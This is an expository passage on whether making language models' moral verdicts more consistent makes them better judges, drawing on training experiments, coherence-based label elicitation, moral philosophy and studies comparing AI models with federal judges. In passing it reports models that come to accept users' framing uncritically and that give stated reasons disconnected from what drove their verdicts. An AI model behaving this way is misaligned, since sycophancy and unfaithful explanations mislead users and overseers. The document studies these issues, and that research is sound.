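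| Measure | Original model | After training | Four random examples | Four targeted examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that flip when the options swap places (ambiguous dilemmas) | 14.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| Sides with the narrator in both tellings of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% | 48.8% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 81.4% | 29.0% |
| Clear-cut dilemmas it calls irresolvable (out of 587) | 5 | 3 | 103 | 32 |
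| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | not comparable | not comparable |

Training more than halved the model's verdict flips but barely reduced its tendency to side with the narrator. The model also became more willing to accept the user's framing and worse at interpreting fables. It used "must" and "should" more and "because" and "although" less, and the share of its advice that was indirect fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. The researchers suggest, but have not tested, that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict takes the easiest premise to find, which is the one in the user's message.

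The evidence on framing is weaker than the evidence on flips, because a model has to judge whether a reply accepts the user's framing. The table's figures are the small model's scores of its own replies. A larger model put the same replies at 54.3% before training and 58.6% after, so both sets of scores rose, but their levels differed greatly. The fable result doesn't depend on a model's judgment, but picking the moral that matches a reference answer partly tests reading comprehension, and a drop of 3 points doesn't show that the model's verdicts on real conflicts got worse.

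Two variants of the training produced about the same stability as the main version. One replaced the novels with model-written dilemmas, and the other applied the training to the model's private reasoning as well as its visible answer. Both sided with the narrator about 4 points more often than the main version. The researchers ran each version only once, all on the same small model, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

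The four-example results suggest that stability under reordering is easy to achieve. Random examples lowered the flip rate more than the training did, yet with them the model accepted the user's framing in 81.4% of cases and judged 103 clear-cut dilemmas irresolvable. A developer who tracked only the flip rate would have preferred the random examples to the training. The targeted examples improved stability the most and also made the model side with the narrator less often, but they too raised acceptance of the user's framing, from 5.2% to 29.0%.

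The stability also did not carry over to comparing human-written arguments. On that task, the trained model's preference reversed with the order of the arguments on 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

### Labels chosen for mutual coherence

The methods so far make a model agree with itself across versions of one question. A more ambitious method looks for agreement across different questions, and it bears directly on whether consistency can take a model past its human teachers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call it Internal Coherence Maximization. It takes a pile of unlabelled examples and a model that has learned only to predict text, and searches for the set of labels that fit together best according to that model. The score for a set of labels is

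*U* = α · Σ ln *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions)

Here *y*ᵢ is the label on example *x*ᵢ, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The sum is high when the model could guess each label from all the others. Counting contradictions rules out, for instance, labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true.

One of the paper's examples has four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on a software test is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Four sets of labels avoid contradiction. One set favors honesty and cheating, and another favors lying and correct code. In both, the labels on one topic are a poor guide to the labels on the other. The remaining two sets, one favoring lying and cheating and the other favoring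 honesty and correct code, are equally consistent. The model gives the set favoring lying and cheating a lower probability because it fits badly with what the model has learned about the word "harmless". The choice between these two sets therefore depends on what the model absorbed from its training text.

The search begins with eight randomly labeled examples. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

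The most striking result comes from a task in which the model sees two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and must say which the man wrote. Five people got about 60% right. Their labels never contradicted one another but were often wrong. The coherence method reached 79.7% without any labels, almost the same as training on the correct answers (80.5%). So searching for coherence can take a model well past human judges, at least where the training text contains the relevant knowledge and the people asked are bad at using it.

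The method also did better than training on human labels at predicting which of two chatbot replies people would find more helpful and harmless, by 68.0% to 65.5%. This task is closer to ethics, but the gain means less because the human training labels came from one person each, while the test answers were majority votes of four people. As in the earlier comparisons with single annotators, a method can win just by predicting the majority view. Voting by a stronger model was not enough to get the same gain, since training on majority votes of ten GPT-4o answers did no better than training on the single human labels (65.2%).

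The method can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. To show this, Wen and colleagues made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model which of two poems was better. It did no better than chance, because nothing in its training linked quality with the sun.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why such methods work. If a model finds a set of labels highly predictable, it could describe them briefly, so maximising coherence amounts to preferring the explanation that is simplest for that model. The paper proves that this improves accuracy when the pretrained model closely approximates the process that generated the data. For moral questions, that process is people writing about right and wrong. If most of them share a prejudice, a simple and coherent set of labels may reflect it.

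Wen and colleagues did not test their method on moral judgments, but Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) did in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, using four open models. On about 2,000 everyday judgments from Delphi's training data, the method's labels matched the human ones at least 81% of the time for every model. Training on these labels did slightly better than training on the human labels for three of the four models. On ETHICS, a benchmark of short scenarios grouped by moral theory, models trained on human labels did better than the method's raw labels, but further training on the method's labels closed the gap on most tasks.

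The gains varied a lot by type of question. On commonsense judgments, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 65% to 86% and Mistral 7B from 67% to 96%. On questions about which of two outcomes was more pleasant, which the benchmark uses to represent utilitarianism, Llama rose only from 52% to 60% and Mistral from 49% to 60%.

These results show that a model can recover ordinary moral opinion without labels, but not that it can improve on that opinion. As with Delphi, the models are still scored against the answers of paid workers. ETHICS also leaves out ambiguous scenarios on which annotators disagreed, so it contains few of the close calls where people and models are inconsistent. Both datasets are public and may have been in the models' training data.

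Alizadeh and colleagues also report a large drop in social bias. On the human-rights statements used to test Delphi, the pretrained models were wrong 12% of the time, chatbots 10%, and the coherent labels 4%. This test suits the method, though, because the right answer to every statement is "true", and a search for mutually predictable labels tends to give every example the same label. Wen and colleagues added the check for contradictions partly to prevent this. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a pull towards uniform labels. A fairer test would include false statements, such as claims that some group has a right to other people's property.

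Methods that search for coherence can also find the wrong concept. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave models political statements that varied both in truth and in whether they leaned left or right. They tested several methods that need no task labels, including a less computationally intensive variant of Wen and colleagues' method. Most of the methods sorted the statements by political leaning, even when the prompt was about truth. With online comments, they tended to pick up toxicity even when the question was about something else, such as sexual content.

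In another test, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to maths problems with political claims about what ought to be done. A good method would give confident verdicts on the maths and uncertain ones on the political claims, which have no agreed answer. None of the methods did this reliably. Combining several of them, or adding training on easy questions with known answers, helped only partly.

Moral verdicts are exposed to both problems. Labels that sorted acts by whether liberals or conservatives would object to them could be as free of contradictions and as easy for a model to predict as labels that sorted acts by right and wrong. Canavan and colleagues could see the mistake because they knew which statements were true, but a researcher working with moral verdicts would have to notice it by reading the labels. For a similar reason, Wen and colleagues suggest that people write the principles,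 let the method label which replies follow them, and then check whether the model has understood the principles as intended.

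## Whether a more consistent moral judge is a better one

Any method that makes a model's verdicts more consistent can also leave them consistently wrong. Whether such methods are worth using depends on why consistency matters in a moral judge, and the oldest answer is fairness.

### Treating like cases alike

Aristotle held that justice means treating like cases alike. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), the British philosopher R. M. Hare argued that a similar requirement follows from the meaning of moral words. Someone who judges that a person ought to do something must judge the same about anyone in a relevantly similar situation, even if the judge would be the one to suffer. Hare called this universalizability. In his example, A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors send debtors to prison. B would like to say that he ought to send A to prison, but then he must also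 say that C ought to send B to prison, which he is unlikely to accept.

Occasion noise clearly breaks this requirement, because the two cases differ only in their date. A surgeon who would give the kidney to patient A on Monday and patient B on Thursday can't point to a difference that justifies the change. But the requirement doesn't help the surgeon decide which verdict to keep, and it doesn't rule out terrible views held consistently. Hare discussed a Nazi so committed that he would want to be killed himself if he turned out to be Jewish. Hare conceded that logic alone cannot refute such a fanatic, but thought that few people really are like this.

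Equal treatment can also leave people worse off. If a judge who always scores a broken promise 9 replaces one who gave 5 half the time and 9 the rest, half of the promise-breakers do worse and nobody does better. Derek Parfit called a similar problem for egalitarians the levelling-down objection. A defender of consistency can reply that people can at least predict a steady judge and organise against one who is too harsh, but that is a small benefit to someone who gets 9 for an offence that deserves 6.

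### What removing a contradiction gains

Another argument is that people improve their moral views by noticing contradictions in them. Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar (2012), in *Moral Reasoning on the Ground*, argue that much everyday moral reasoning works this way. One person points out that another has judged two similar cases differently, and the other must either find a relevant difference or change a verdict. In his familiar argument about charity, Peter Singer points out that most people think it would be wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to avoid ruining their own clothes, but see nothing wrong with not spending the price of those clothes to save a child far away.

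Someone who can't find a relevant difference between letting a nearby child drown and not giving to charity could start giving, or could decide that it is fine to let the child drown. Hardly anyone takes the second option, because people are much surer that they should save the child than that they may keep their money. The contradiction only shows that something has to change, and the improvement comes from this difference in confidence.

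Whether consistency makes a judge more accurate depends on which verdicts the judge changes. Suppose two cases have the same right answer, and a judge gets each one right 70% of the time, independently. The verdicts agree 58% of the time, and when they agree they are right 84% of the time (0.49 / 0.58). In the other 42% of cases they conflict, so exactly one is right. If the judge tosses a coin to decide which verdict to apply to both cases, overall accuracy stays at 70%. If the judge chooses the right verdict in 60% of conflicts, accuracy rises to 74%. If the judge chooses it in only 40%, perhaps because the judge is more confident in prejudiced verdicts than in correct ones, accuracy falls to 66%.

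Agreement between a judge's verdicts on linked cases is therefore some evidence that they are right, but only if nobody has forced them to agree. After the coin tosses, the verdicts always agree but are still right only 70% of the time. Training a model to be consistent can make consistency a less reliable sign of accuracy in the same way. In the Google DeepMind study, training more than halved a small model's verdict flips but barely changed how often it sided with the narrator.

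A coherent set of moral views can also be wrong. John Rawls described moral reasoning as adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit, a state he called reflective equilibrium. Richard Brandt objected that fitting beliefs together makes them more credible only if some of them were credible to begin with. For example, a slaveholder's beliefs about property, scripture and human nature might support one another well and still be wrong.

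The best reply is that prejudices are rarely as coherent as they look. Defenders of slavery often claimed that enslaved people were incapable of learning, yet some American states made it a crime to teach them to read, which would have made little sense if the claim were true. Critics could use such contradictions because the defenders had not removed them. This is a reason to look for contradictions in a model's verdicts, but also to worry about training them away, since the training may remove the evidence of a prejudice while leaving the prejudice in place.

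### Less noise with the same bias

The argument from accuracy is stronger, because the error equation guarantees that a judge with less noise and the same bias makes smaller errors on average. But it is hard to check that the bias is the same. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared the sentences that language models and judges gave. The researchers acknowledged that nobody knows the correct sentence, so they used the judges' average as a benchmark. Every model deviated less from that average than the judges did, which the researchers took to mean that the models are closer to any plausible correct answer.

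A model can be more consistent than human judges, and close to their average, but still be less accurate than they are. Suppose that judges give an average of 48 months for some offence, with a standard deviation of 12, and that the right sentence is 36. The judges' mean squared error is 288, which is 12² for the gap between their average and the right sentence plus 12² for their spread. A model that always gives 56 months is only 8 months from the judges' average, but its squared error is 20² = 400. A model that always gives 48 months has a squared error of 144, half the judges' figure. A model that always gives the same sentence, if that sentence is above the judges' average, beats the judges only when it is less than about 5 months above it. A study that measures only the distance from the average cannot show on which side of the average the right sentence lies.

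### Reasons that change with the case

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, would object to preserving a judge's policy, because a formula fitted to a judge assumes that each fact always counts in the same direction. He argues in *Moral Reasons* (1993) that a fact need not do so. Having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to the friend. But if you learn that your friend stole it from a library, Dancy thinks you have no reason at all to give it back to your friend, rather than a reason outweighed by the library's claim. If he is right, a judge who gives each fact a fixed weight will be consistent but will sometimes be wrong because the weights are fixed.

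Critics reply that the example shows only a badly stated principle, and that the real reason was to return things to their owners. Particularists expect every repaired principle to have its own exceptions. But the dispute matters less for noise than it might seem, because Dancy's view doesn't allow the same act in the same circumstances to be right one day and wrong another. Nearly all moral philosophers accept that two cases cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other way. A particularist therefore has no more reason than anyone else to defend the reversals in the retested dilemmas, where only the characters' names had changed.

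The objection does count against training a model to ignore a particular detail in every story. A user's claim to have done nothing wrong usually adds nothing, but it might matter in a story about whether the user is capable of remorse. A model could instead treat the same detail differently in different stories, as Dancy thinks a good judge does. But the developer then can't easily tell sensitivity from noise, because any two stories differ in some way that a judge could cite as the reason for a different verdict.

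### When wavering is useful

A judge's inconsistency can show that a case is hard. If a model leans 55 to 45 towards "wrong" and a developer makes it say "wrong" every time, asking again will no longer show users that the question was close. But a single noisy answer doesn't reveal this either, and most people ask only once. It is better to sample many answers and tell the user how they split, which removes the noise but keeps the information.

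People may also waver because they have changed their minds, as some of Keswani and colleagues' participants seem to have done. This is a good objection to fitting a model once and never updating it, but it doesn't justify random variation, since a person who has changed their mind wants the new verdict every time.

When two people have equal claims, some inconsistency may be fair. John Broome has argued that if a good can't be divided between people with equal claims, a lottery gives each person's claim some of the respect it deserves. If a consistent judge slightly favours the younger of two patients with equal claims to a kidney, the older patient loses every such tie. A noisy judge would sometimes choose the older patient, but the odds would be uneven, and the noise would also affect cases in which the claims are not equal. A hospital that wants a lottery would do better to hold a real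 one, limited to ties and with known odds.

### One judge for everyone

Many people make moral decisions about jobs, loans, medical treatment and punishment, and they are inconsistent in different ways. If they all start using the same consistent model, it may decide against the same people every time. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman (2022) argue that an arbitrary decision by a single institution often does no serious wrong, because the person can try elsewhere. They argue that it is wrong when many institutions use the same system, or systems built on the same data, and arbitrarily shut a person out of a wide range of opportunities.

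Suppose a deserving person applies to ten institutions. In one arrangement, each institution has its own judge, who wrongly refuses 10% of deserving applicants at random. In the other, all ten use one perfectly consistent judge, who refuses the same 10% at every institution.

| | Ten independent judges | One steady judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average wrong refusals per person | 1 | 1 |
| People refused at least once | 65% | 10% |
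| People refused by all ten | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |

The average number of errors is the same, but the steady judge concentrates them on fewer people. This might be acceptable if each refusal does a small and separate harm, since most people would be spared. It is far worse when a person needs only one acceptance, as with a job or a home. Even a steady judge that refused only 2% of deserving applicants would leave that 2% with nothing, compared with almost nobody under the ten error-prone judges.

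Sharing a judge can also lower the overall quality of decisions. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan model two firms that hire from the same group of candidates. Each firm can use its own evaluator or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either evaluator. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire gets the next name on the same list, without an independent evaluation of the candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that in some conditions each firm does better by choosing the algorithm whatever the other firm does, yet the two firms together hire worse people than if both had used their own evaluators.

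The comparison makes the ten judges look better than they may be, because it assumes that they err independently. If all ten employers dislike the same accent, an applicant with that accent fails everywhere even without a shared system. A consistent judge's errors are also easier to find, because an auditor can test it on thousands of invented cases and get answers that don't vary by the day. One correction then helps everybody, but one bad update also harms everybody, and an appeal is nearly worthless if the same model hears it. Creel and Hellman suggest adding randomness to such systems, which would deliberately bring back some noise.

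### Precedent and sympathy in a war crimes appeal

Courts are a good place to compare a consistent judge with inconsistent ones, because the law settles some of what should count. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges (31 according to later papers) an appeal based on a real case from an international tribunal. Each judge had 55 minutes to decide one easily understood legal issue. The researchers varied whether a weak precedent favoured the defendant and whether the materials described the defendant sympathetically, and each judge saw one of the four versions.

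The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the rates at which they upheld the conviction differed by 45% (presumably percentage points) between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. With only about 16 judges per defendant, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 75 points. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and other legal and policy considerations, but not the defendant's character. *Can law students replace judges in experiments of judicial decision making* (2024) reports the opposite result for 91 students at elite law schools who were given the same appeal. Their decisions were strongly associated with precedent but not with sympathy.

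Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, put the appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Like the students, it was strongly affected by precedent and not by sympathy. Several prompts meant to make it behave more like the professional judges had little or no effect, including one that asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and one that told it outright to consider sympathy. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that the language model Claude drafted and Posner and Saran edited, adds that GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

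GPT-4o followed a different policy from the judges, not a less noisy version of theirs. A formula fitted to the judges' decisions would have given sympathy a large weight and precedent almost none, and GPT-4o did the reverse. In a lecture summarised in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner suggested that this is because language models learn from judicial opinions, which give the "official story" of how judges decide and leave out many of their actual motives. If so, a model trained on text may copy the policy people profess, whereas judgmental bootstrapping copies the policy they practise. The professed policy could well be better, since people often fail to live up to their stated principles.

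Posner and Saran doubt that the more consistent judge was better in this case. They argue that most people would not consider students qualified to be judges, so resembling students is a bad sign. In his lecture, Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" But students lack many things that judges have, and they may be unqualified for reasons other than their indifference to the defendant's character. Posner and Saran also suggest that judges depart from strict rules to avoid unjust results, which would make this apparent weakness a strength.

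The experiment gives only limited support to this defence. Sympathy worked in both directions, so the unsympathetic defendant faced worse odds on a legal question that had nothing to do with his character. If the judges believed that character should count, they could have said so in their reasons, and the lawyers could then have argued about it. The precedent was weak, though, so it isn't clear that the judges were wrong to ignore it or that GPT-4o was right to respond to it so strongly. The experiment also doesn't test what GPT-4o would do if following a precedent led to an obviously unjust result.

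### Which state's law applies to a car crash

Posner and Saran's later paper, *Silicon Formalism*, uses an experiment with a clearer answer key. Klerman and Spamann (2022) reported the original experiment in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*. They gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes each to decide which state's law governs a car accident. The French article *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* describes the design. Half of the judges applied Wyoming's firm rule, which selects the law of the state where the accident happened. The other half applied South Dakota's looser standard. Klerman and Spamann read that standard to mean that the law of the state where both parties live should govern. They also varied whether the accident took place in Kansas or Nebraska, and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic.

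Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, a Czech report on the later paper, gives the share of decisions that followed the law.

| Judge | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

A judge who tosses a coin could score 50%, but so could a perfectly consistent judge. One who always chose the law of the place of the accident would be right every time in Wyoming and wrong every time in South Dakota, and one who always chose Kansas law would also be right half the time. Asking GPT-4.1 the same question repeatedly would show whether its answers were noisy, but the answer key is needed to see that they were often wrong.

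Sympathy had no significant effect on either the judges or GPT-5. This weakens the defence that judges depart from the law to do justice, because judges who did so should have favoured the more deserving party. But South Dakota's standard leaves judges some discretion, so an apparent error may be a deliberate choice, as Posner and Saran acknowledge. Judges may also have preferred the content of one state's law, and Klerman and Spamann's design can't fully separate that preference from the effect of having a rule rather than a standard. Still, discretion does not easily explain the mistakes the judges also made under Wyoming's firm rule.

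On this question GPT-5 was probably the better judge, but the task was narrow. Real judges have clerks to research such points, and the original study came out in 2022, so GPT-5 may have been trained on its materials. GPT-5's perfect record on which state's law applies is also little evidence about how it would handle cases the rules don't settle. For very close cases, Posner said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." That preference is about who should answer for a close decision, so a more accurate model would not change it.

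### Whether a steady verdict rests on the right reasons

The judges who decided the appeal gave sound legal reasons but left out the fact that seems to have moved them. A model could do the same. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Haas and colleagues therefore distinguish moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them based on morally relevant considerations. They argue that evidence of competence helps predict how a model will behave in new situations, whereas good performance on familiar questions may not carry over.

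Their paper describes three obstacles. The facsimile problem is that a model may imitate moral reasoning it has read without understanding it. Moral multidimensionality means that many moral and non-moral facts can bear on a verdict, and which ones matter depends on the context. Moral pluralism means that a model used around the world serves people with different moral standards. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that competence can also require motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and that current models lack competence in this more demanding sense.

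Joshua May, a philosopher who worked on the *Nature* paper, explained the proposed tests to UAB Reporter (2026). Models have read most of the standard dilemmas and the commentary on them, so testers need new cases that models can't answer from memory. One example in the paper involves an unusual family relationship created by artificial insemination. Testers should also run each case in several wordings and formats, and change some facts that matter and others that don't. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference.

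Unlike an ordinary consistency test, this one changes both irrelevant and decisive facts. Suppose a tester changes an irrelevant detail in 100 stories and a decisive one in another 100. A model that calls every act "not wrong" changes no verdicts in either set, so it would look perfect if the tester measured only the first. A model that tosses a coin changes about half of its verdicts in both sets. A competent model changes almost none in the first set and almost all in the second, always in the right direction.

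*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tests consistency at an earlier step, by checking whether a model identifies the same moral features in a story after changes that should not matter. The researchers chose to measure stability because using another language model to mark the answers would raise doubts about that model's own competence. But a model that overlooks the same person's suffering every time would also be stable. Libert and colleagues found that their industrial agents acted or waited depending on the wording, and they treat coherence only as a prerequisite for competence.

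In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) score how well a model identifies, weighs and combines the relevant features of a case, using human experts as the standard. They warn that tests which point out the relevant facts in advance may overestimate models' ability, and several models they tested did worse than ordinary people when relevant facts were mixed with irrelevant ones. *Position* (2026) proposes also checking whether a model can work out what its commitments require in practice. For example, a model might consistently rank honesty highly but be unable to tell whether staying silent about a friend's affair is dishonest.

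A model's stated reasons may have no connection with how it reached its verdict. Posner makes this point about AI judges, and the federal judges' opinions suggest that it applies to people too. Spamann and Klöhn found the influence of sympathy by changing the defendant and checking whether the verdict changed, and testers can do the same with a model. If changing a fact changes the verdict, but the stated reasons never mention that fact, the reasons are incomplete.

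Such tests work only when people agree about which facts matter. Nearly everyone agrees on whether the surprise party and the day of the week matter, but people disagree about a defendant's character, a relative's claim on one's help, or a family's standing in a quarrel over a pregnancy, and the answer can differ between cultures. Haas and colleagues suggest that researchers may need a global effort to build separate evaluations for different cultures. A model that blamed the wealthy parents in English and sided with them in Chinese might then pass the evaluations for both cultures, provided it responded to facts that matter in each culture and not just to the language of the question.
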